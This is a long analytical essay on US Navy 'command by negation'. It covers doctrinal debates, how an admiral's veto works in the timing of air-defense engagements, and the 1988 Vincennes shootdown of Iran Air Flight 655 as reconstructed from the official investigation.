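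Virgadamo agrees with Schaub that command by negation is not mission command, but writes that subordinates do not have to seek approval before acting defensively. He adds that "defense is not initiative." This suggests a better version of Schaub's claim. The admiral delegates less of the offense than of the defense, so a captain who wants to attack may need approval because the admiral never delegated that decision, not because of command by negation.

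Schaub might also mean that the senior approves actions by default but still monitors each one. If so, he is right that subordinates are being supervised, and some may take this as distrust. But it would not slow them down unless they stopped to see whether the senior would object.

Many captains probably do stop, and Schaub has more support on this point. Kit de Angelis and Jason Garfield, in a 2016 article that Kikuchi discusses, complained that the Navy had designed composite warfare for command by negation but turned it into a tool for micromanagement. They described staffs at higher headquarters using chat to send ships "rudder and engine orders", which is roughly like telling a driver when to turn the wheel and press the accelerator. In 2018 Admiral Scott Swift, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote that the Navy's core manuals made mission command the default, but that most officers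 with more than a year in the fleet would know that it was not. These are experienced officers' opinions, not survey results, so they do not show how common the habit is, but they suggest that Schaub mistook a common practice for the rule.

If so, Schaub's remedy may not work, because an admiral who sends rudder orders under one doctrine could send them under another. Schaub wants the Navy to replace every mention of command by negation in its doctrine with the language of mission command. He expects changes in selection, training and promotion to follow, but his own historical example is a reason to doubt this. In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King, commanding the Atlantic Fleet, issued a directive criticizing officers who told subordinates how to do a job as well as what to do. Schaub finds that American commanders at Guadalcanal were still exercising detailed control almost two years later,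 and he concludes that King had failed to build his ideas into the institution.

### When the enemy attacks the network

A more practical objection is that command by negation depends on communications, even if every admiral follows the rule. Virgadamo writes that it assumes the commander can find out what his subordinates are doing and can reach them to stop it. Doerr and Kennedy recognized in 1986 that jamming, battle damage or deliberate radio silence could cut off those communications.

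Virgadamo argues that the Navy should learn to operate without forms of control closer than mission command, because they may be unavailable in a war with a major power. He does not claim that mission command always produces better decisions, and he considers the experimental evidence for that limited.

When communications fail, the subordinate keeps his delegated authority, but the admiral can no longer receive his reports or veto his decisions. The arrangement then resembles mission command if the subordinate understands the purpose of the operation well enough to continue alone. If he has learned to depend on frequent corrections, he may hesitate or make a choice the admiral would have stopped. He also may not know whether the admiral is silent because he agrees or because he never heard him.

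Defenders can reply that the doctrine already allows for this. Virgadamo acknowledges that the composite warfare manual covers the need to operate with communications cut or radios silent, and calls for mission-type orders that fit the commander's intent. He writes that the arrangement can work in theory without communications if the admiral has made his intent clear. He thinks that in practice the Navy relies on its network because it lacks precise words for the tasks it assigns. This criticism applies more to how the Navy prepares its officers than to the veto itself, since a veto that sometimes fails does no harm if neither the admiral nor his subordinates count on it.

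### Proposals for a dispersed fleet

The problem became more urgent in the 2010s, when the Navy began planning to spread out its ships to counter China. In January 2015 Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden and two colleagues proposed "distributed lethality". Surface ships had mostly escorted carriers and struck targets on land. Under the proposal, groups of them would carry more antiship weapons and hunt enemy ships on their own, forcing the enemy to defend in several directions. In 2018 the Navy expanded this into a fleet-wide concept called distributed maritime operations.

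Andrew Beeler argued in 2017 that distributing weapons would achieve little unless the Navy also distributed the authority to use them. According to Kikuchi, Beeler wanted commanding officers to fight their ships independently and break from the way carrier strike groups exercise command. De Angelis and Garfield likewise wanted captains to be able to act with little or no guidance once fighting began. Schaub proposed preparing for this by training groups of ships more often outside the composite warfare commander's control and without relying on their networks.

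Captain Bill Shafley emphasized what an admiral says before the ships separate. In a 2020 essay that the U.S. Navy quotes in *Fleet Warfare*, he concluded that formal orders are for watchstanders and planners, while a statement of intent is for commanders. He had found that he needed to clarify his planners' wording himself before his subordinates could share his understanding and take sensible risks. Daniel Stefanus similarly thought that in what he called the "Dark Battle", fought without communications, subordinates would need to know in detail how their commander thinks and what he would permit, which requires a closer relationship than most staffs have with their ships.

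Others doubted that independent captains could win a modern missile battle. Kikuchi describes Robert Rubel's argument, which distinguishes three ways of fighting at sea. In a structured battle, ships coordinate their movements and fire. In a melee, each attacks whatever it can reach. In sniping, scattered ships ambush a stronger enemy. Independent captains suit melees and sniping, but Rubel thought missile combat called for a structured battle whenever possible. A ship's missiles can travel far beyond the range of its own sensors, so the captain has to get target locations from elsewhere. The enemy's defenses are also likely to stop missiles from a single ship, so several ships have to fire together.

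Dmitry Filipoff went further and argued that a higher commander, not each ship's captain, should hold the authority to fire antiship missiles. He warned in 2023 that few ideas had as much potential as mission command to undermine massed fire. Swift generally favored decentralizing but accepted that a senior commander who could see the whole battle might spot weaknesses that no single ship's captain could see. Rubel added that a distant headquarters might know more about a captain's surroundings than the captain does, although it could equally know less.

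These are good arguments against leaving everything to individual captains, but they do little to support command by negation. For ten ships to fire at the same moment, someone has to choose the target and set the time, either by direct order or in a plan made in advance. An admiral's veto is more useful in defense, where ships have to respond separately to sudden attacks and the admiral mainly wants to prevent mistakes.

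The sociologist Anthony King has suggested another way to coordinate, which he calls "Mission Command 2.0". Commanders of equal standing work closely with one another instead of each following the senior's intent separately. In the earlier example, the destroyer captain would arrange for a neighboring ship to cover his station before he left. Kikuchi thinks mission command may develop in this direction because it could keep a force working together after it loses contact with headquarters. But the neighbors still need to reach each other, so jamming every radio in the area would defeat this as well.

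### The Navy's position in 2025 and 2026

The Navy formally adopted mission command in April 2020, according to Kikuchi's study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, published in English in January 2025. That month the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard revised *Naval Warfare*, the Navy's main statement of doctrine. The 2020 doctrine describes three approaches to command. In command by direction, the commander watches the battle and gives orders. In command by planning, he tries to work out every move beforehand. In command by influence, the doctrine's other name for mission command, he explains the result he wants and relies on his subordinates' initiative. The Navy prefers command by influence but accepts that commanders often combine the approaches.

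A year later, in *Fleet Warfare*, the U.S. Navy still described composite warfare as its current command structure and accommodated it by calling command by negation a form of mission command. The Navy also admitted that nobody had yet tested how well the arrangement would work in fleet warfare on a global scale. Kikuchi expects the tension between freedom and coordination to continue, because the Navy wants its ships to operate apart while massing their fire through a network.

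In January 2026 Admiral Caudle introduced the Navy Warfighting Concept in *C-NOte #4*, a message to the fleet. He wants tailored battle groups that can concentrate their fire or disperse to become harder to target. They are to fight under an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework", in which a commander's freedom depends on "demonstrated situational competency". Officers who have shown that they can handle a situation would presumably get more latitude.

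Caudle does not mention or replace command by negation or the composite warfare commander. He also does not explain who will judge an officer's competence, or whether a senior who grants more freedom will still expect to hear about each action in time to stop it.

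## How a veto works in an air-defense engagement

To stop an air-defense shot, an admiral has to hear about it, find something wrong with it and get an order through in time. He may have ten minutes, or no time at all. Suppose an unidentified aircraft approaches a carrier strike group during a crisis, coming from the north, where a destroyer is on guard. The air and missile defense commander (AMDC) is aboard the cruiser and the admiral is aboard the carrier.

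### From standing orders to intercept

The admiral and the AMDC begin to control the engagement before anyone detects the aircraft, through the **weapons control status**, a standing order that sets what a ship may fire at. Its three settings appear in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2020), a list of radio code words that all the services share. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. In this example the status is weapons tight.

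The group also has **preplanned responses**, which set out what each ship will do when a certain threat appears, so the AMDC doesn't have to compose a plan on the radio.

The destroyer's radar then detects the aircraft. The crew starts a track and shares it over Link 16. For now the aircraft is a "bogey", an unidentified contact.

To identify an unknown aircraft, the crew interrogates it by IFF, calls it on the radio and compares its path with the routes airliners and friendly aircraft should be using. They also listen for its radar. If the radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, the aircraft may be about to launch a missile. The AMDC can ask any ship for more information by sending "checkprint" and the track number.

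In radio calls, "bandit" means an aircraft that the crew has positively identified as an enemy, but it does not authorize anyone to shoot. "Hostile" means an enemy that crews are cleared to fire on. The Air Land Sea Application Center warns users not to confuse this call with the same word in a data-link identity or in the rules of engagement. An admiral who sees a track marked hostile therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone has cleared a shot. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine also distinguishes the authority to identify a target, to commit forces against it and to engage it, so a different officer may hold each authority.

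Once the AMDC concludes that the aircraft is about to attack, he can first tell the destroyer to "cover" the track, which means assigning missiles to it without firing. The destroyer answers "birds affirm" if it is ready to engage. This exchange also gives the admiral early warning that an engagement may follow.

The AMDC then decides to shoot. He reports the track's number and identity and his intention to engage over the command net, the voice circuit that links him to the admiral and the other warfare commanders. The admiral can order him to stop. If the admiral says nothing, the AMDC orders the destroyer to fire, and its crew reports "birds away" when the missile leaves the ship. If the missile destroys the aircraft, they report "splash". If it misses, the AMDC has to decide again with less time.

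A ship under direct attack can skip some of these steps. If the aircraft had already launched a missile at the destroyer, the captain could have fired in self-defense and reported it as he fired. The AMDC and the admiral would have had the same few seconds to stop him.

### Orders that stop a shot

Most orders to stop have no effect on a missile that is already in the air. The table gives the Air Land Sea Application Center's definitions of these orders.

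| Order | Meaning | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | A particular ship or aircraft must not engage the track | The definition does not cover them |
| Cease engagement | Stop action against one target | Continue to intercept |
| Cease fire | Stop firing or do not open fire, but keep tracking | Continue to intercept |
| Hold fire | Emergency order to stop firing on one target | The crew destroys them |

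"Hold fire" is the order to use if the missile has left the ship. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, a Navy flight manual, defines it the same way. The order can work only while the crew can still command the missile to destroy itself.

Navy crews also say "break engage" when they drop a target. The shared list does not include the phrase, and "break" on its own is an instruction to a pilot to make a hard turn. The closest equivalent is "cease engagement", which means to break off from one target and prepare to engage another. If the crew understands "break engage" that way, a missile already in flight will continue toward the target.

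"Hold fire" means different things for guns and missiles. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Gunnery Officer*, a guide to naval gunnery commands, it means do not shoot, but keep the guns' aiming solution. Gun crews use it when they are unsure what the target is. For missiles, it is an emergency order to destroy a weapon in flight. "Weapons hold" sounds similar, but it is a standing restriction and does not recall a weapon already fired. An admiral with ten seconds left has to pick the right phrase, and the listener has to understand it the same way.

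### The veto window

The **veto window** is the time between the moment a senior can know of an intended action and the last moment at which an order can stop it. For a missile launch, it depends on how far away the crew detects the target, how fast the target approaches and how close it can safely come. If the crew waits until the last useful moment to fire, the window is:

*window = (R − m) / v − m / u − i − r*

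Here *R* is the target's distance at detection, *m* is the shortest distance at which the crew can accept an intercept, *v* is the target's speed and *u* is the interceptor's average speed. The crew takes *i* seconds to identify the target and *r* seconds to report. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

Suppose radar detects a bomber raid at 300 km, closing at 250 meters per second. The bombers can release their missiles well before they reach the ships, so suppose the AMDC wants to hit them by the time they are 100 km away. They reach that point after 800 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 900 meters per second needs about 111 seconds to get there, so the last useful launch is at 689 seconds. If identifying the bombers takes 20 seconds and reporting them takes 10, the admiral has about 11 minutes before that launch. He can question the AMDC, send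 a fighter to look and still have time to change his mind.

A sea-skimming missile leaves much less time because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. The distance to the radar horizon in kilometers is about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. With an antenna at 15 meters, a missile flying at 5 meters appears about 25 km away. At 300 meters per second, it will arrive in 84 seconds. The table assumes the crew must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, with the same interceptor and the same times to identify and report.

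| Seconds after detection | Event | Distance of incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missile appears over the horizon | 25.2 km |
| 20 | Crew identifies it | 19.2 km |
| 30 | Admiral has the report | 16.2 km |
| 62 | Last useful launch | 6.7 km |
| 67 | Interceptor reaches it | 5 km |
| 84 | Missile would hit the ship | 0 |

The admiral has about 32 seconds between the report and the last useful launch. If it takes five seconds for him to give the order and for someone to relay it to the person at the firing controls, he has about 27 seconds to decide.

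The AMDC may also want time for a second shot in case the first misses. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, they have to launch it within about 48 seconds of detection. This cuts the admiral's window to about 18 seconds. The ship could fire two interceptors together instead, but it would use up its missiles faster.

The admiral may have less than 18 seconds to stop the launch, because under command by negation the AMDC is supposed to act without delay. If the AMDC fires as soon as he finishes his report, the admiral has no time to stop the launch. The interceptor will meet the incoming missile about 13 seconds later, and until then only "hold fire" can help. The admiral has the full 32 seconds only if the AMDC waits, which the doctrine does not require.

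The admiral can gain time by asking for earlier reports. If the destroyer reports a possible engagement as soon as the track appears, the admiral will know 10 seconds after detection and have about 52 seconds before the last launch. But for part of that time, nobody will know what the target is. The crew could also identify the target faster, but would make more mistakes. The *Navy Supplement to the DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2011) describes this tradeoff in its definition of emergency signals, which announce a threat requiring immediate action but sacrifice "some measure of evaluation".

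Detecting the missile farther away helps much more. If a surveillance plane picks it up at 100 km, the admiral has more than four and a half minutes. A faster missile reduces the time available. At 900 meters per second, a missile that appears at the horizon leaves only 17 seconds until the last useful launch, which is too short for the crew to finish identifying it. They could fire in time only by shortening the identification or letting Aegis engage automatically. In either case, the admiral would have no chance to object before the launch.

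### Six conditions for a veto to work

Having enough time is only part of the problem. If the AMDC is about to make a mistake, the admiral can stop him only if all of the following are true:

1. The report reaches the admiral.
2. The admiral pays attention to it.
3. He can see that the action is wrong.
4. He is willing to overrule the AMDC.
5. The crew hears and understands his order.
6. The crew can still stop the action.

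A report can fail to reach the right person even inside one ship. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accidental launch of two missiles just after midnight. The tactical action officer, who directs a ship's weapons for the captain, gave an order to the operator of the target-acquisition system, who relayed it to another operator at the firing console. About a minute later, the second operator said he was preparing to fire. The first operator acknowledged this without objecting, and the second pressed the button. The officers in charge, who might have objected, were astonished when the first operator reported the launch to them afterward.

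Doerr, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, expected the senior commander to monitor subordinates selectively, so an admiral will miss some of what they do. The United States Naval Reserve Intelligence Program suggests that two cruisers can take turns running air defense in 12-hour shifts, but a group with only one admiral needs to decide which officer can use his veto while he sleeps and how much that officer may do without waking him.

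The hardest part of a veto may be seeing the error. The cruisers Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024 each shot down an aircraft that the crew had wrongly identified as a threat. When a crew misidentifies a track, Link 16 can send the same mistake to the admiral's display. The display will then match the AMDC's report, but the match doesn't independently confirm the identification. Navy intelligence officers use a stricter test. Under the U.S. Navy's dictionary, intelligence is confirmed only when three sources report it and none of them derived its report from the others.

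The U.S. Navy's 1995 doctrine on command and control warned that an officer who watches an event himself has some sense of how uncertain it is, but can lose that sense when he gets the information secondhand. It added that elaborate displays in a command center can take on "an appearance of infallibility". The admiral might still catch an error if he knows, for example, that one of the carrier's fighters is returning early with a broken transponder.

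The admiral also has to be willing to act on what he knows. If he stops a correct shot, the incoming missile may hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard. The AMDC usually has a better view of the air battle than he does and more recent practice at air defense. An admiral who has only a suspicion and 20 seconds to resolve it has good reasons to stay silent, even though he has the authority to veto the shot.

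The commander's order may also fail to reach the crew in time. The enemy may jam the radio or imitate an American voice. Crews have a code word for suspected imitation, "gingerbread", and can demand a coded response to check who is speaking, but this takes more time. The crew may have launched before the right person hears the correct order.

#### Why 90% reliability is not enough

Suppose each of the six conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the admiral would stop only about half of the mistakes he should. To stop 90% of them, he would need each condition to hold more than 98% of the time.

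The veto matters only when the AMDC is making a mistake, so a veto that fails about half the time does not make half of all engagements go wrong. If the AMDC is wrong in 1 shot out of 100, a veto that works 53% of the time leaves a little under 5 mistaken shots in 1,000.

The conditions are probably not independent. Jamming can block both the report and the order to stop, and a large raid can distract the admiral, crowd the radio nets and leave less time before launch. A late report makes several of the other conditions less likely to hold. Weather may also have more than one effect, because the atmosphere bends both radar and radio waves. After American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea, an article from CIMSEC, a forum for writing on naval affairs, argued that the ships had not accounted for environmental data that would affect any antiair engagement.

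If the conditions depend on each other, the 90% figures alone do not determine the chance that all six hold. It could be as high as 90%, if they always fail together, or as low as 40%, if no two ever fail at once. Common causes such as jamming raise the chance above the 53% expected if the conditions were independent, but they also concentrate the failures in the worst moments.

For example, suppose that each condition holds 95% of the time in the 80% of engagements that are easy, and 70% of the time in the 20% that are hard. The average for each condition is still 90%. The veto now works 61% of the time overall, but only 12% of the time in the hard engagements. An admiral who judged his veto by quiet exercises would greatly overestimate how often it would work in a large attack.

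### What silence means

If the AMDC reports that he is about to fire and hears nothing back, the admiral may agree, may be listening to someone else, or may never have received the report. The AMDC cannot tell which, and he fires because the rule treats silence as consent.

An operator in a military chat room can test the connection by typing a single period, and anyone who receives it replies with two. A reply shows that the connection works, but not that the admiral is paying attention to it. Crews call a data-link message that did not arrive "hollow".

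An acknowledgment is better evidence of agreement, but it is not proof. The U.S. Navy defines it as a message from the addressee that the information arrived without error. A member of the admiral's staff can acknowledge a report that the admiral has not heard, and the admiral can acknowledge one before he has thought about it. The operator in the accidental launch got an acknowledgment before he pressed the button.

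The AMDC could insist on hearing "I agree" before every shot. This would remove the ambiguity but turn command by negation into asking permission, and a broken radio could then prevent the group from defending itself. A more practical compromise is to ask for an acknowledgment when there is time and go ahead without one when there is not. The AMDC would then at least know when he was acting without a second opinion.

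The air and missile defense commander (AMDC) should be careful about how much weight he gives to the admiral's silence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 shots he intends to take are mistakes, and that the admiral never stops a correct one. If the veto works 53% of the time, the admiral stops about 27 mistakes. Of the 973 shots that go ahead, 23 are still mistakes, or about 2.4%, roughly half the original 5%. But in the hard engagements, where the veto works 12% of the time, the admiral stops only 6 of the 50 mistakes and 4.4% of the remaining shots are wrong, so the AMDC learns almost nothing from hearing no objection.

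### When the admiral interferes too much

An admiral who worries about missing a mistake may intervene whenever he has doubts, which can do more harm than good. In the same example, suppose he still stops 27 of the 50 mistakes but also stops 3% of the 950 correct shots. That is about 28 correct shots, slightly more than the mistakes he prevents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. On a peacetime patrol near civilian air routes, he might accept it to avoid shooting down an airliner. During a missile attack, stopping correct shots could lose him several ships.

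A captain who is used to interference may also hesitate after each report. If he pauses for 20 seconds in the sea-skimmer example, he loses the chance to fire a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, his chance of stopping the missile falls from 91% to 70%. The admiral's interference in earlier engagements can therefore weaken the ship's defense even when he does not intervene in this one.

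An admiral who spends his time on one ship's shot has less attention for other dangers. His questions also take up radio time the crew may need to report a new missile. Crews have a code word, "ziplip", that limits everyone to critical messages.

The 1995 doctrine describes a point past which more information only delays the decision a commander would have made anyway. It also mentions an old technique called the "directed telescope", in which the commander sends a trusted officer to observe something and report directly to him. An admiral could put such an officer aboard the cruiser to get an independent account of what the air and missile defense commander (AMDC) is doing. The doctrine warns that careless use of the technique damages trust, and the AMDC might reasonably think the officer was there to spy on him.

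When the admiral knows something the AMDC doesn't, he can often pass it on instead of giving an order. "That is our fighter" takes about as long to say as "hold fire", and it lets the AMDC correct other decisions about the same aircraft. If the missile is already flying, the admiral should give the order before he passes on the fact.

### Limits set beforehand

The admiral has much more influence over an engagement before it starts. The 1995 doctrine says that good plans, training and doctrine give a commander "control before the fact". For example, by choosing the weapons control status, the admiral decides in advance what the crew may do if they don't hear from him. Suppose a friendly fighter approaches with a broken transponder, the crew cannot identify it and the admiral's radio has failed. Under weapons free, the crew may shoot it down unless someone tells them it is friendly. Under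 weapons tight, they may not shoot unless they positively, and wrongly, identify it as hostile.

Commanders also divide airspace to keep missiles away from friendly aircraft. *Joint Publication 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air and missile threats, provides for missile engagement zones. Fighters can stay out of these zones or fly in a band of altitudes that missile crews don't fire into. The code phrase "gadabout 25", for example, sets the top of that band at 25,000 feet. The U.S. Navy's dictionary also describes a crossover zone, a strip of airspace between the missiles' area and the fighters' area. When everyone follows them, these boundaries prevent mistaken shots without relying on someone to notice an error in the last 30 seconds.

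Such limits require each ship and pilot to know the current version, and a damaged fighter may be unable to follow its assigned route. Crews call an unidentified aircraft that has not followed the safe-passage procedures a "gopher", so a friendly pilot who strays may look more suspicious. Strict limits can also help an attacker, because under weapons tight an enemy who is hard to identify gets closer before anyone may shoot. If an admiral chooses the wrong limit, the mistake affects the whole force, whereas a bad decision by one captain may affect only one shot.

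The admiral can reduce these problems by setting different rules for different targets. He might let any ship fire at a sea-skimming missile at once, because his veto would probably come too late. For a slow aircraft at 300 km, he could require the AMDC to ask permission, because they would have several minutes to check its identity. For targets between these extremes, he could let the AMDC act unless he objects, and specify how long before launch the AMDC should report. The crew would still have to recognize the type of target. If they mistook an aircraft for a missile, they would apply the rule that gives the admiral the least time to correct them.

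## The 1988 Vincennes shootdown and the senior commander's part in it

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About three minutes before launching the missiles, they told the admiral commanding US forces in the Persian Gulf that they intended to fire, and he agreed.

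Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation for US Central Command, which oversaw American forces in the region. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the engagement from the cruiser's data tapes, radio recordings and the crews' testimony. General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both senior to Fogarty, disagreed with him and with each other on some points in their endorsements of the report.

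### The commanders

During the Iran-Iraq War, American warships began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate Stark that May, captains received new rules under which they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In the week before the shootdown, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military aircraft and airliners. Intelligence officers had also warned of a possible attack over the Independence Day weekend.

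Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the joint task force from the Coronado, which was in port in Bahrain. His force used the titles of composite warfare. Less was the officer in tactical command, the commander of a destroyer squadron was the surface warfare commander, and Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes was the antiair warfare commander. Fogarty did not record in his findings how much authority Less had delegated with the titles, so the titles alone do not show that these officers used command by negation.

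Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defense officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer to coordinate the ship's own air defense. The trusted officer advised Rogers on air threats and also spoke to Less over the radio. His name is blacked out in the investigation report, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Lustig as the officer faulted for not checking what he told the captain.

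### From takeoff to launch

That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes' helicopter, and the cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery went after them. At 10:09, Iranian time, Rogers asked permission to open fire. Less asked whether the boats were leaving. The Vincennes' crew replied that they were coming closer, and the surface warfare commander gave permission at 10:11. The ships were still fighting when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17.

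The table compares the aircraft's recorded position with what the crew did. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Recorded distance and altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Detected the aircraft and labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Identified it as an F-14 and reported this to Less |
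| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told Less that they intended to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and prepared to aim a fire-control radar at it |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterward, began reporting to Rogers that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles left the ship |
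| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The F-14 identification came from a misread transponder signal. IFF Mode II is for military aircraft, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner transmitted only Mode III, code 6760, throughout its flight, but a petty officer on the Vincennes saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

According to Fogarty, the petty officer selected the airliner's track as it left the runway, but his interrogator kept receiving signals from the area around the airport because it did not follow the track unless he moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much farther than normal, so he could have picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty could not identify the aircraft.

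The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the crew's consoles showed the altitude rising. Another petty officer began calling out a falling altitude when the aircraft was within about 15 miles. Fogarty suggests that he may have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. Navy medical experts thought that stress and his belief that he was watching an F-14 had led him to distort the data unconsciously. Lustig could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but passed the report to Rogers as fact.

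The compartment was also chaotic. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and equipment fell off the desks. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. When an officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The findings do not show that anyone told Less about this doubt.

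### What the Vincennes asked Less

Less first heard of the aircraft at 10:20, when Lustig reported an inbound F-14 at 32 miles that had ignored a warning. At 10:21, with the aircraft at 28 miles, Lustig said the Vincennes intended to engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether Less concurred. Less told the ship to warn the aircraft before firing. According to Fogarty's summary, Less concurred on that condition.

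The official accounts of this exchange differ. Fogarty writes that the Vincennes "requested concurrence", while Crist writes that Rogers "requested and received permission". The difference matters because only a captain who needs permission has to wait for an answer.

Crist's wording has some support. Rogers asked his superiors a question and got an answer, and 12 minutes earlier he had asked them for permission to fire on the boats. The rules of engagement let him declare a force hostile on his own authority when there was no time to consult a superior, but in this case he had time for a short call.

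But under the rules, Rogers' main responsibility was also to defend his ship, and captains had a right and a duty to act in self-defense if an attack was imminent. He did not need Less's consent to do so. The message also set out a plan, with a firing distance and a condition for not firing, and did not leave the decision to Less.

The exchange is therefore best described as a statement of intention with a request for agreement. It gave Less a chance to veto the shot. It differed from ordinary command by negation because the crew did not treat silence as consent. The findings do not cover what Rogers would have done if Less had not answered.

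Crist does use the phrase "command by negation", but to describe how Rogers supervised Lustig. Even there the phrase fits loosely, because command by negation would have let Lustig fire unless Rogers stopped him. Rogers let Lustig manage the air picture and relied on his advice, but the ship's standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons.

Less had little time to change his mind. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, so it would reach the announced firing distance of 20 miles about 80 seconds after he heard the plan. Rogers held fire at that point because he was troubled that the crew had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. His delay gave Less about another minute and a half, or about three minutes in all, but the findings record no new report to Less during the delay.

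### Why Less could not catch the mistake

Less received the report, paid attention to it and answered in time. To veto the shot successfully, he also had to see that it was wrong, and he could not. He knew the aircraft only as an F-14 heading for one of his ships, because Lustig had described it that way. If that description had been right, approving the shot would have been reasonable.

The aircraft's identification as military was enough for Less to agree, and the false reports of a descent probably played no part in his decision. They began about two minutes after he agreed, and there is no finding that anyone passed them to him before the launch.

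The Coronado's equipment for receiving Link 11, an older data network similar to Link 16, was not working. Fogarty concluded that without it Less could not have checked the Vincennes's description of the aircraft for himself. The Vincennes was transmitting accurate altitudes over Link 11 while its crew was reporting by voice that the aircraft was descending. The altitude it sent rose from 8,500 feet at 10:21 to 12,500 feet at 10:24.

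Even a working link might not have saved the airliner. When Less gave his answer, nobody disagreed about the altitude, and a fighter also climbs after takeoff. Only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire did the altitude data contradict the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending. To notice this, Less would have had to watch the altitude and also know what the crew believed.

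Less's staff had one useful piece of information that did not come from the Vincennes. On 28 June the task force had sent its ships a schedule listing Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday. But the staff kept the airline schedules in the Coronado's operations office and had not plotted the flights in the compartment where Less was following events.

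He might have dismissed the schedule even if he had seen it, since the flight was late. The Vincennes crew checked their own copy without finding a match. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the combat information center, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure.

Less's one addition to the plan was an order to warn the aircraft, but a lack of response could not show whether it was an enemy or an airliner whose pilots were not listening. The Vincennes sent the warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one civilian. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military one. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring the civilian one either, because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings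 also did not make clear which aircraft they were addressed to. Rogers still counted the lack of an answer as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

Each senior officer repeated what his subordinates told him, so the mistake continued up the chain of command. About half an hour after the launch, Less's command reported that the Vincennes had shot down an Iranian F-14. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

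### What the crew of the Sides saw

The frigate Sides, under Commander David Carlson, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had the aircraft on its own radar. The crew saw that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting in Mode III. One sailor challenged it and then decided that it was an Iranian airliner. A shipmate recalled that they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. Another witness said that people in the ship's combat information center were excited and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

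Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat, citing among other reasons its path past the Sides, the absence of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Less than a minute before Rogers fired, Carlson noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane to the west. His reasons for ruling out a threat would also have applied to an F-14 that was not attacking his ship, although accounts sometimes treat his judgment as a correct identification.

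At about 10:20 the surface warfare commander ordered the Vincennes to take tactical control of the frigate Sides, which put the ship with the better picture under the captain who was making the mistake. Lustig, who had misidentified the aircraft, was also responsible for telling Less what the Sides and the Elmer Montgomery could see, including any evidence against his own view.

The Sides could still have objected directly, since its tactical action officer had heard the F-14 report on the command net linking the Vincennes with Less. Instead, the frigate sent the aircraft one of the last warnings. The findings record no message from the Sides telling Rogers or Less that the aircraft might be civilian, and Fogarty does not address why in his opinions.

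In 1989 Carlson argued in *Proceedings* that the Vincennes' crew had been too aggressive in the weeks before the shootdown and had been looking for a chance to fight. His argument shifts much of the blame to the pursuit of the gunboats, which began before the airliner took off. Less and the surface warfare commander had more time to stop that fight, but they again depended on Rogers' account, and when Less asked whether the boats were leaving, the answer came from a crew that wanted to fire on them.

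### The findings and the objections to them

Fogarty concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared the blame because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude directly on commanders' large displays, and that an officer in Lustig's position not also have to serve as the radio talker to the admiral.

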